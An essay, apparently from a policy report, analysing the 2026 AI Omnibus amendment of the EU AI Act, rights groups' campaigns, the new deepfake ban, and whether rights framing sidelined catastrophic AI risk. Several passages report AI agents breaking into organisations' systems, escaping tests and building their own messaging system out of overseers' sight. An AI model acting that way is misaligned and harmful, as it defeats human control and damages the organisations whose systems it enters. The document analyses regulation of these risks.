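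The emphasis on security is understandable because the Commission had a small team and fresh evidence that agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Safety groups want the Commission to go further. In November 2026 The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French organisation CeSIA asked EU leaders to back full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims about computing power and test results for itself. Such checks would also help in discrimination cases, where much of the evidence would come from the developer's own tests.

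Rights groups can report such a case themselves through the AI Office's complaint tool. A group could, for example, submit the results of its own tests on a hiring model. CDT Europe also gained some influence over the advice the Commission receives when its deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, became one of two elected co-chairs of the AI Act's Advisory Forum at a meeting on 16 November 2026. Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents there as possible subjects for the Forum's work.

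## The 2026 amendment of the AI Act

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply in less than nine months. The proposal became known as the AI Omnibus (an omnibus is a law that makes many amendments at once). Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Rights groups had spent three years getting safeguards into the Act and now had to defend them before anyone had applied them. They saved part of what the Commission wanted to remove but could not stop the delay. They also opposed the final text, although it bans AI systems that make sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people).

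### The case for reopening the Act

The technical standards meant to detail the high-risk rules were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise companies. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) argued that applying the rules anyway would raise costs and slow innovation. It estimated that its changes would save between €297 million and €433 million.

The proposal was also part of a wider effort to make the EU more competitive. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) cites reports by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta on the economic cost of accumulating rules, and repeated calls from EU heads of government for simpler laws. The same document says the EU's information and communications sector added €791 billion in value in 2022, and even the higher savings estimate equals only about 0.05%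 of that. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the Commission's estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that looser rules could strengthen foreign technology companies.

The missing standards are a better argument for delay. Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions, answered it in a joint statement of 12 March 2026, which the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent to the Dutch Senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The networks pointed out that the standards are voluntary and that the Commission could have issued its own "common specifications" instead. The law could have applied without standards, but a small company would have had to guess how much bias a regulator would tolerate, and some countries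 had no regulator to ask. A shorter delay, with common specifications ready by the end, would have dealt with most of these problems.

### The old and new rules

The table compares the 2024 Act with the Commission's proposal and the adopted law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Proposal, November 2025 | Adopted law, July 2026 |
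|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Once support for companies was ready, by December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | Once support was ready, by August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Listed systems that the provider considers not high-risk | Public registration, with reasons and countries | No registration | Registration without the summary of reasons or the countries |
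| High-risk AI in machinery | AI Act's high-risk rules | No change | Equivalent requirements under machinery law |
| Equality and human-rights bodies | May request documents, with no set route | Must go through the market surveillance authority | Same, but they keep their powers under other laws |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission promote it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee a level |
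| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Only providers of high-risk systems may use them | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model | Same, where strictly necessary |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The amendment delayed the rules for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months. For some systems the delay will last much longer, because the rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell identical copies to private employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by nine groups, warns that this gives providers a reason to rush products out before the deadline. Software soon becomes outdated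 if nobody improves it, which limits the advantage, but how much depends on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Without registration, outsiders would have had no sign that a provider had exempted its own system from the high-risk rules. Under the adopted law, they can still see who made the system, what it is for and which exemption the provider claims, but no longer why the provider thinks the exemption applies or in which countries it sells the system. Journalists and benefit claimants cannot request the full assessment, though national authorities can.

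The change for equality and human-rights bodies could slow down investigations. If such a body suspects that a hiring tool rejects older women, it must now ask the market surveillance authority for the test results, and that authority must get them from the company if necessary. Equinet and ENNHRI feared delays and filtering, and in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, the Irish human rights commission (IHREC) warned of "procedural gatekeeping". The final text partly addresses these concerns by requiring a reply without undue delay and preserving the powers these bodies have under other laws. Bodies with strong powers under national law therefore lose little, but those without them depend on the market surveillance authorities, and delays in setting up those authorities were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

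The Commission must add requirements equivalent to the AI Act's to the machinery rules by August 2028. These should cover, for instance, a factory robot that uses a camera to stop when someone's hand comes too close. EDRi and its partners object that machinery law deals with physical safety and may miss bias or the monitoring of workers. The objection is partly right, because the new requirements will bind manufacturers but not the employers who use the machines. However, software that monitors workers or assigns tasks based on their behaviour is on the separate list of high-risk uses, and probably stays on it even when built into a machine.

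Rights bodies disagreed about sensitive data. The nine groups fear that companies will routinely use data on people's health, ethnicity or sexual orientation to develop AI. Equinet and ENNHRI generally supported the wider exception, provided strict safeguards applied. A narrow exception makes sense, because recruiters usually lack the ethnicity data they would need to test for bias. The law allows companies to process sensitive data only if other data would not be enough, and requires them to delete it once they have corrected the bias.

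Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover can now use simplified technical documentation, which only smaller firms could use before. The groups reply that company size is a poor guide to risk, and they are right, since a company with 50 employees can sell software that ranks millions of job applicants.

The amendment strengthened enforcement in one respect. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within the largest online platforms. It can inspect premises and act on complaints. A rights group with evidence against a major chatbot can therefore approach one office in Brussels instead of regulators in several countries.

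### The ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

Spain proposed the new prohibition during the Council's negotiations. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, records that Belgium supported the aim but did not want the prohibition to delay the Omnibus.

The law bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. An app sold for undressing people in photographs is therefore illegal, and so is a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards and does this on a simple request. If a user defeats good safeguards, the maker has not broken the ban, as long as it responds properly to misuse it observes or others report. The user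 is in breach if they were acting professionally. The AI Act does not cover purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would be dealt with under other laws.

The law's preamble justifies the bans much as a court would, naming the Charter rights they protect, including dignity, private life and the rights of the child, and explaining why the limits on free expression and business are proportionate. Lawmakers had spent years arguing about face recognition but agreed on these bans within months, probably in part because no interior ministry wanted to keep using "nudification" apps.

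### From the letter of the 127 to the call for rejection

The campaign began before the Commission had published its proposal. On 13 November 2025, 127 organisations signed a letter against the planned changes, as ENAR's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025) announced. They included Privacy First and NJCM, which had helped defeat SyRI. In the letter, Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, the signatories asked the Commission to stop reopening the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws, to enforce them properly, and to involve civil society and affected communities. They warned that providers could soon "secretly exempt themselves from all obligations". Providers could already exempt themselves from some duties, but deleting the registration duty would have made those exemptions secret.

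By the time Parliament and the Council began negotiating, both wanted to keep registration. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), which 41 organisations and experts signed on 15 April, welcomed this but asked for the complete entries. It also asked lawmakers to preserve fundamental-rights bodies' access to documents, and opposed Parliament's plans to reduce the Act's control over regulated products, including medical AI. The signatories still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole proposal.

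Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed about regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. EDRi and its partners blame pressure from industry and the German government for the machinery exception. In June the nine groups, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty, called on Parliament and the governments to reject the deal. Parliament adopted it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

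The campaign thus failed in its main demand, since the EU reopened the Act and postponed its most important duties. The result is still better than the Commission's proposal. Registration survived in a reduced form, companies kept a weaker duty to train staff, and only machinery was removed from the Act's general rules. Fundamental rights impact assessments also survived, although some in industry wanted to abolish them. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) credits civil society with saving registration. The groups probably helped, but this was also an easy concession, because a database entry costs a company very little. They won only fixed dates on the delay, which was the main purpose of the Omnibus.

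Their procedural complaints are stronger than their record of success suggests. The Commission said it did not carry out an impact assessment because the changes were technical and there were no policy options worth comparing. This is hard to accept, since it could have compared a delay of six months with one of sixteen, or either with common specifications. The charge that it did not consult properly needs more qualification, because a call for evidence in autumn 2025 drew 513 responses from a wide range of people and organisations. However, ECNL reports that the Commission invited mainly companies to its "reality check" meetings on how the rules worked in practice.

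ECNL regards a companion proposal, the Data Omnibus, as the greater threat. The proposal, still under negotiation in May 2026, would narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. This could weaken the AI Act without changing its text, because the Act's rule that providers cannot exempt listed systems that profile people depends on that definition. A company that could say its data were not personal because it could not identify anyone could also deny that it was profiling people.

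### Why the groups opposed a package with new bans

The nine groups called the harms from sexual deepfakes "real and severe", but they feared that the ban's wording could lead companies to block lawful adult content, sexual health information or research. They also said the ban focused on whether a person was identifiable, when the real issue was consent. This criticism is partly unfair, because the adopted text makes consent the test and excludes many harmless uses. The worry about excessive filtering is more reasonable, since a company that fears a fine may block anything that looks risky.

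They also argued that the bans belonged in the regular review of prohibited practices under Article 112 of the Act, with proper consultation. But the Commission would still have had to propose a new law after such a review, and victims would probably have waited longer for protection.

Their main reason was the rest of the package. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* warned that a "headline ban" should not distract from delayed safeguards and weaker transparency. Lawmakers had not addressed other abuses, including emotion recognition by police and migration authorities, and the export of systems that are illegal to sell in the EU. By June, Parliament could only accept the whole deal or keep the existing Act. Rejecting the deal would have meant going without the new bans, at least for a time, but the high-risk rules for hiring, credit and public benefits would have applied from August. A group could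 sensibly prefer that outcome and still want deepfake apps banned, though someone whose classmates or colleagues were already using such an app could just as sensibly prefer the deal.

### The late Advisory Forum

The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum in which companies, civil society and academics advise the Commission and national governments. The call for members closed in September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, but in April 2026 the Forum still did not exist. Thirty organisations complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the Forum was the Act's only formal channel for such advice and could have advised on the Omnibus. The Forum first met on 19 June, three days after Parliament had voted on the Omnibus.

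The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as a co-chair in November 2026 to represent the non-commercial members for two years. An executive of the Portuguese software company Starkdata represents the commercial members.

The post gives Lázaro Cabrera more access than power. The Commission can ignore the Forum's advice, and she must share the leadership with industry. The AI Office also suggested the first topics, AI companions and AI agents, which are not closely related to welfare software and hiring tools. But she will hear about enforcement plans early, and can press for the Forum to discuss the impact assessment questionnaire before the Commission completes it. If the Forum had existed in autumn 2025, it could not have blocked the Omnibus, but a written objection from the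 Act's own advisory body would have made it harder for the Commission to call the changes technical.

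## Did the rights framing push catastrophic risk aside, and why?

European rights groups for the most part gave catastrophic risk little attention, but the evidence that their framing kept the subject out of EU policy is much weaker. The AI Act's strictest duties on model developers deal with this kind of risk, and the gaps in those duties mostly have causes other than the rights framing.

### What the groups asked for, 2020 to 2026

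The Reclaim Your Face campaign of 2020 dealt only with biometric surveillance. A year later, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, backed by 114 organisations, made nine demands, none of them about weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. It did call for the EU to be able to add new bans "as technology develops", but it was referring to "emerging risks for fundamental rights".

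After the extinction statement of May 2023, the groups did discuss catastrophic risk, but mostly critically. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), which advised civil society and its funders on how to influence the Act's enforcement, warned that organisations with longtermist views "shift policymakers' attention away from existing, real-life harms". It also recommended research to classify the systemic risks of general-purpose models, which could have led the groups towards catastrophic risk. In evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, Privacy International (2025) called artificial general intelligence "poorly defined" and the idea of an AI singularity, a sudden runaway in machine intelligence, "futuristic". EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published a month before the Act's rules on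 systemic risk took effect, described the Act's bans and safeguards as a response to risks to fundamental and consumer rights.

The rights framing did not always push catastrophic risk aside. AlgorithmWatch's 2025 position paper acknowledged long-term risks, and both rights and safety groups signed 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) about the Code of Practice.

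In 2026 some campaigners began to combine the two concerns. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition run with the campaign group PauseAI, asks the EU to strengthen data protection and to work towards a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had signed the 2021 rights statement, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. But WeMove Europe campaigns on many subjects, and the large European digital-rights organisations did nothing similar.

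### Was catastrophic risk missing from EU policy?

By 2026 catastrophic risk had a firm place in EU law. The most capable models come under binding rules, and developers of such models that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice must always assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Discrimination and privacy have a weaker position in the Code, so if either concern was pushed aside in this part of the law, it was fundamental rights.

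EU leaders have also raised the subject internationally. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen promised to keep pursuing an international agreement despite American resistance.

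The AI Act's bans are the best evidence for the accusation that the rights framing pushed catastrophic risk aside. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that all of them concern how AI is applied to people, and none limits what a system may be capable of. The Act forbids social scoring but allows a developer to build a model that could help design a virus, provided that the developer assesses and reduces the risk. The list of bans looks much like a shorter version of what rights groups wanted. But their influence was mixed, because in 2021 they also requested a power to add bans, which would have made it easier to prohibit a dangerous capability later, and lawmakers refused.

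Product-safety law explains the most important gap better than the rights framing does. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market, which leaves it unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares notes that OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required. The rights groups had opposed the product-safety design from the beginning, but the law they wanted would not have closed this gap either, because it also focused on systems in use.

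The state of AI in 2021 is probably enough to explain why the Commission's first draft left out catastrophic risk. The best-known language model then was GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs but could not carry out long tasks by itself. Regulating software by its intended purpose suited most of the AI on sale. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, Parliament and the Council wrote rules for general-purpose models, while the rights groups were campaigning as hard as ever. That would be surprising if the groups' framing had kept catastrophic risk out of the first draft.

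Industrial policy later threatened the rules on catastrophic risk more than the rights framing did. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on general-purpose models in November 2023. In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year delay to parts of the Act, including the rules on these models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Six days later, the rights groups published their letter against any delay. They had their own reasons, but by opposing any delay they also defended the rules on catastrophic risk.

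The groups therefore did not keep catastrophic risk out of the law. They may have weakened the effort to regulate it by withholding support, but that effect is harder to measure.

### Why did the groups leave it aside?

The reason is partly legal habit. Rights lawyers are used to identifiable victims, such as the man Moscow police arrested after a one-man protest. The court in the SyRI case turned away two writers because they could not show that the system had processed their data, and nobody can yet show that a future pandemic has harmed them. But habit cannot be the whole explanation, because the same court heard organisations acting in the general interest, and Reclaim Your Face wanted to stop cameras that many cities had not yet installed. Rights bodies also work on climate change, where many of the victims are not yet born, and ENNHRI, the network of national human rights institutions,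 intervened in the main European climate case.

Another reason is that the groups had seen welfare software and face recognition hurt people, while catastrophic risk was a forecast. If this were the main reason, their views should change as evidence accumulates, and one prominent official's did. In February 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, named inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human-rights risk from AI's rapid expansion (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). On 7 September, after several AI agents had escaped from tests, he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". But when British rights groups wrote to their prime minister three months later, they did not mention the escapes.

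Few of the groups had the right specialists, and Iwańska and colleagues acknowledged that many organisations lacked the technical expertise for some of the research needed on the AI Act. A privacy group without that expertise has good reason not to test AI models for biological weapons knowledge itself, but less reason to stay silent about the risk. It could cite government testers, much as campaigners against face recognition can cite laboratory results on error rates.

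Differences in funding may explain less than some figures suggest. Loi and colleagues, in AlgorithmWatch's position paper, cite $336 million for AI safety research from Open Philanthropy, an American funder with roots in effective altruism. Comparing this with the small budget of Reclaim Your Face exaggerates the gap, because one is among the world's largest AI safety funders and the other is a single campaign. Amnesty International raises more than €300 million a year worldwide, though it spends only a small part of this on AI.

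| Camp | Funding | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $336 million | Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety research, from a 2023 overview |
| Rights groups | Less than €47,000 | Support for one campaign, Reclaim Your Face, up to August 2021 |
| Rights groups | More than €300 million a year | Amnesty's worldwide income for all its work |

Scarce money can explain why a small organisation kept to its existing subjects, but not why the groups avoided catastrophic risk in particular. Much of the new money was in that area, so an organisation that simply followed funding would have moved towards AI safety. European funders may have discouraged this, however. In their guide, Iwańska and colleagues urged funders to consider the concern that effective altruist groups could draw attention away from existing harms.

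The groups' documents suggest that distrust motivated them more than money did. Loi and colleagues describe a "general encroachment" of effective altruist ideas, staff and money into politics. They cite a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. They also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for companies, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no one will survive to care about them if it does not.

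But distrust of AI companies can equally support strict rules on catastrophic risk. Fight for the Future, an American digital-rights group that has led campaigns against AI surveillance, drew that conclusion in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said that people cannot trust the industry to regulate itself and should demand rules that deal with past harm and prevent future harm. The European groups could have said the same in 2023 without giving up any of their criticism of the companies.

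The groups also feared losing lawmakers' time to catastrophic risk, and in Britain they had reason to. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness complained that the government had described the scope of its planned AI bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a bill would do little about the chatbots people already used. The fear was less justified in Brussels because the AI Act covered both rights and catastrophic risk, though negotiators had limited time for each.

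Inexperience and lack of expertise explain the groups' silence in 2021 well. For the years after 2023, distrust and competition for attention are more convincing explanations. Some of the neglect also comes from ordinary specialisation, which occurs on both sides. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), for example, leaves human-centric AI, the distribution of AI's gains and the health of democracy out of scope, though it calls these questions urgent.

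### Could the right to life cover a catastrophe?

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life as well as to refrain from killing. In 1993, two years after experts had warned the authorities, methane exploded at a rubbish tip beside a poor neighbourhood of Istanbul and killed 39 people. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. Under the ruling, states must regulate dangerous activities, supervise them and inform the people at risk. This duty could readily extend to regulating a company that is developing a model its own experts consider dangerous.

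Rights law has dealt with mass death before. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a worldwide treaty on civil and political rights, stated that the right to life requires governments to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to private groups. That duty would naturally extend to checking whether AI models help people make such weapons.

The closest precedent for a diffuse, long-term danger is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, decided on 9 April 2024. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, and four of its members, complained that their government was doing too little about climate change and that this exposed them to deadly heatwaves. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private life under Article 8, because it had not set a carbon budget and had missed its own earlier targets. The court chose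 not to decide the case under Article 2, but said that the principles under both articles were very similar.

An association in Portugal could try the same route by complaining that the government allows companies to sell AI models that can help attackers shut down hospitals.

The association must first show that it may bring the case. In the Swiss case, the four women failed because they had not shown that climate change affected them personally and severely enough, but their association succeeded because the court made an exception for climate change, which threatens everyone and places much of the burden on future generations. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), about toxic waste dumped around Naples, the court declined to extend this exception to associations complaining of local pollution. The Portuguese association would have to argue that the danger from AI is more like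 climate change than like local pollution. The argument is reasonable for a danger that crosses borders, but no court has accepted it.

The association would also have to show that the danger is real and imminent, as Article 2 requires. The Swiss women could rely on decades of climate science and on deaths that had already happened. The Italian judgment helps the association, because the court did not let the authorities use scientific uncertainty about the dumping's health effects as an excuse for doing nothing. Government tests in which AI models broke into simulated networks would help too. A case about hospitals might therefore succeed, but judges would probably consider a case about human extinction too speculative, because it would have to rest on experts' estimates of something that has never happened.

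Causation is a smaller obstacle in a rights claim against a state than in a lawsuit against an AI company. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that liability rules require an actor, an action and a harm. His example is about 1,200 OpenAI agents that built themselves a messaging system through steps that were each rational, and no single step explains the result. This would be a serious problem for a hospital suing the company. In the Swiss case, however, the court asked whether reasonable measures by the state would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not whether it would have happened anyway. Under that test, the Portuguese judges would only have to decide whether the government had neglected sensible precautions, without finding out which agent sent which message.

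The government's best defence would be that the Commission is responsible for the rules on the most capable models. The association cannot sue the EU in Strasbourg. In Luxembourg, a person who directly challenges an EU law of this kind must normally show that it concerns them individually, which becomes harder the more people a danger threatens. The Court of Justice rejected the *Carvalho* climate case, brought by families from several countries, on that ground in 2021.

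Even a victory would come slowly. The Swiss women began their case in 2016 and won more than seven years later, and the judges let Switzerland choose its own measures. A similar judgment on AI might require the state to set limits on risk and have them checked independently. That would be worth having, but litigation is poorly suited to models that change every few months.

Few people have yet argued about AI, as lawyers did about the climate, that governments are already violating the right to life. Türk comes closest. In his September speech, *HRC63*, Türk (2026) asked for agreed red lines and independent verification and said that human rights "offer a way to navigate these difficult issues", but he did not say that any government was already violating the right to life. In Britain, during the AI inquiry by parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, its chair, Alton (2025), quoted warnings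 by Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton about existential threats. The committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records a hearing with Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher known for his pessimism about controlling advanced AI. But according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), the three principles that the committee identified as fundamental were equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, and did not include the right to life.

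### Was the neglect costly?

Safety advocates can point to how unprepared Europe was in the summer of 2026. The Commission had few people to evaluate models and had to ask companies what had happened in their laboratories. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards against AI threats are "entirely inadequate". Even some of the support that rights groups gathered against the AI Omnibus might have made a difference if it had been used earlier to demand more inspectors and compulsory outside tests.

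CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* compares AI with aviation. European rules require that any failure that could destroy a large aircraft have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. An aircraft in continuous flight would then suffer a given failure of this kind less than once in 114,000 years on average. Nobody can give a comparable figure for an AI model. A government can apologise to parents it wrongly accused of fraud and compensate them, however late, but it cannot do that after a catastrophe that kills most of the people it should have protected, so delays in prevention are especially harmful.

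Nobody knows what the groups' support would have achieved, and this is the argument's weak point. Interior ministries ignored them on face recognition, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules despite the groups' objections. The groups might have had no more success with frontier AI.

Rights groups answer that the failures of 2026 were failures of accountability. A company did not report an incident, regulators depended on documents that companies chose to hand over, and most testing took place in private. The groups had complained about self-assessment, secrecy and understaffed regulators since 2021. If a state cannot make its own tax office explain why it flagged a family, it will struggle to make a foreign company account for an escaped AI agent. Loi and colleagues want today's decisions to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives".

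This argument is persuasive about what any regulator needs, but it is incomplete. An inspector who is independent and can demand documents still needs criteria for deciding which capabilities are dangerous and when to stop a training run. The groups would also need to support limits based on such criteria, or at least leave room for them in their demands.

The Commission's own advisers combined the two concerns. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement by the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers on 16 November 2026, calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for AI. The advisers want stronger testing for autonomous systems and for uses that are hard to reverse, more capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies, and regulation that protects fundamental rights and human agency.

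### Two letters in late 2026

Two open letters show how far apart the campaigns remained. Three safety organisations wrote to EU leaders in November, and Uuk summarises their demands. The Open Rights Group and its allies wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 1 December.

| | Safety letter, November | Rights letter, 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell | Leaders of ten organisations, including Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and 5Rights |
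| Main dangers | Cyberattacks and loss of control | Discrimination, and AI in life-changing decisions without proper scrutiny |
| Examples | AI systems that attacked European IT systems | Black people denied housing and welfare; AI used in asylum decisions |
| Main demand | Full enforcement of the EU's existing rules | A new British law based on human rights |
| Oversight | EU capacity to verify companies' claims, and an international Technology Stability Board, as Canada proposed | An independent regulator with enough power and money |
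| Limits on AI | Removal of models from the market if necessary | Bans on technologies incompatible with human rights, without exemptions |

The rights letter contains nothing about frontier or catastrophic risk, and none of the demands in Uuk's summary of the safety letter concerns discrimination or privacy. The circumstances partly explain this difference. The EU already had rules for the most capable models, whereas Britain had no comprehensive AI law. The British groups were also writing because the government had missed a 14 November deadline to answer the human rights committee's report, so they kept to the report's themes. But they were proposing the minimum contents of a general AI bill, and their letter did not mention that AI agents had broken into companies' systems that summer.

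Their proposals would still help with those incidents. They want binding duties on everyone involved in an AI system, from development to use, including the companies that train the models. The independent regulator they propose would need much the same powers to inspect and demand information as the safety groups want for the EU. 5Rights had already worked with The Future Society and Pour Demain on the 2025 letter about the draft Code of Practice, which both camps wanted to change. A British AI bill could give them another draft to work on together.
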